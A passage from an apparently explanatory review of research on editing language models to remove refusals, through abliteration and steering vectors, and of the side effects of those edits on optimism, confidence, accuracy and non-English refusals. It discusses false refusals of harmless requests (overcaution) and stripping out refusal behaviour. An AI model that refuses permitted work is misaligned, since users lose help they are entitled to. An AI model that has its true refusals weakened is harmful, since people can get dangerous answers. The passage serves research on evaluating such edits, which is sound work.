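The closest evidence comes from *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a draft by an independent researcher (Fafuła, 2026). It compares Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-30B with versions edited to remove refusals altogether. Each model read the same briefings on 60 Polish companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next week. The four models made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

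The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 points in Gemma (margin 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). They also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, but the findings about wording and confidence are exploratory.

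A test of accuracy would have missed all of this, because no version predicted the market better than chance. The models also kept answering in the required format. But removing refusals completely is a much broader edit than orthogonalised ablation, and the comparison covered only one kind of decision, taken in a single step. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about narrow edits, though an editor could easily repeat the comparison with one.

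Fafuła also found that one edited model came with an outdated chat template (the file that formats a conversation for the model), which garbled its instructions. He discarded those results and reran the model with the right template. Anyone comparing a downloaded edited model with the original should check that both receive exactly the same text, or the comparison may measure a formatting error.

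Few studies check whether a model's answers to questions it used to refuse are correct. A wrong answer still raises the compliance rate, and MMLU doesn't specifically test those questions. The work on Chinese political refusals found invented details in some answers, but the main studies of pseudo-harmful requests measured only whether the model answered. This gap matters most in medicine and computer security, where a confident wrong answer can be worse than a refusal.

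The usual tests also miss effects in languages other than English. All of Goyal and Daumé's data are in English, as are XSTest and OR-Bench. An edit built from English requests might fail to remove false refusals in Polish or Hindi, or might weaken true refusals more in those languages than in English. Jafari and colleagues tested steering across languages, but that test measured whether the model switched to the intended language and stayed relevant, not whether it refused requests.

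Operators may also want to combine edits, for example one against false refusals and another for a friendlier tone. Aravindan and colleagues leave open whether several optimised vectors work together. Testing each edit separately is unlikely to be enough. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other did so in opposite directions. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. An operator who combines two edits therefore has to repeat the capability and safety tests on the combination, including the test with disguised requests.
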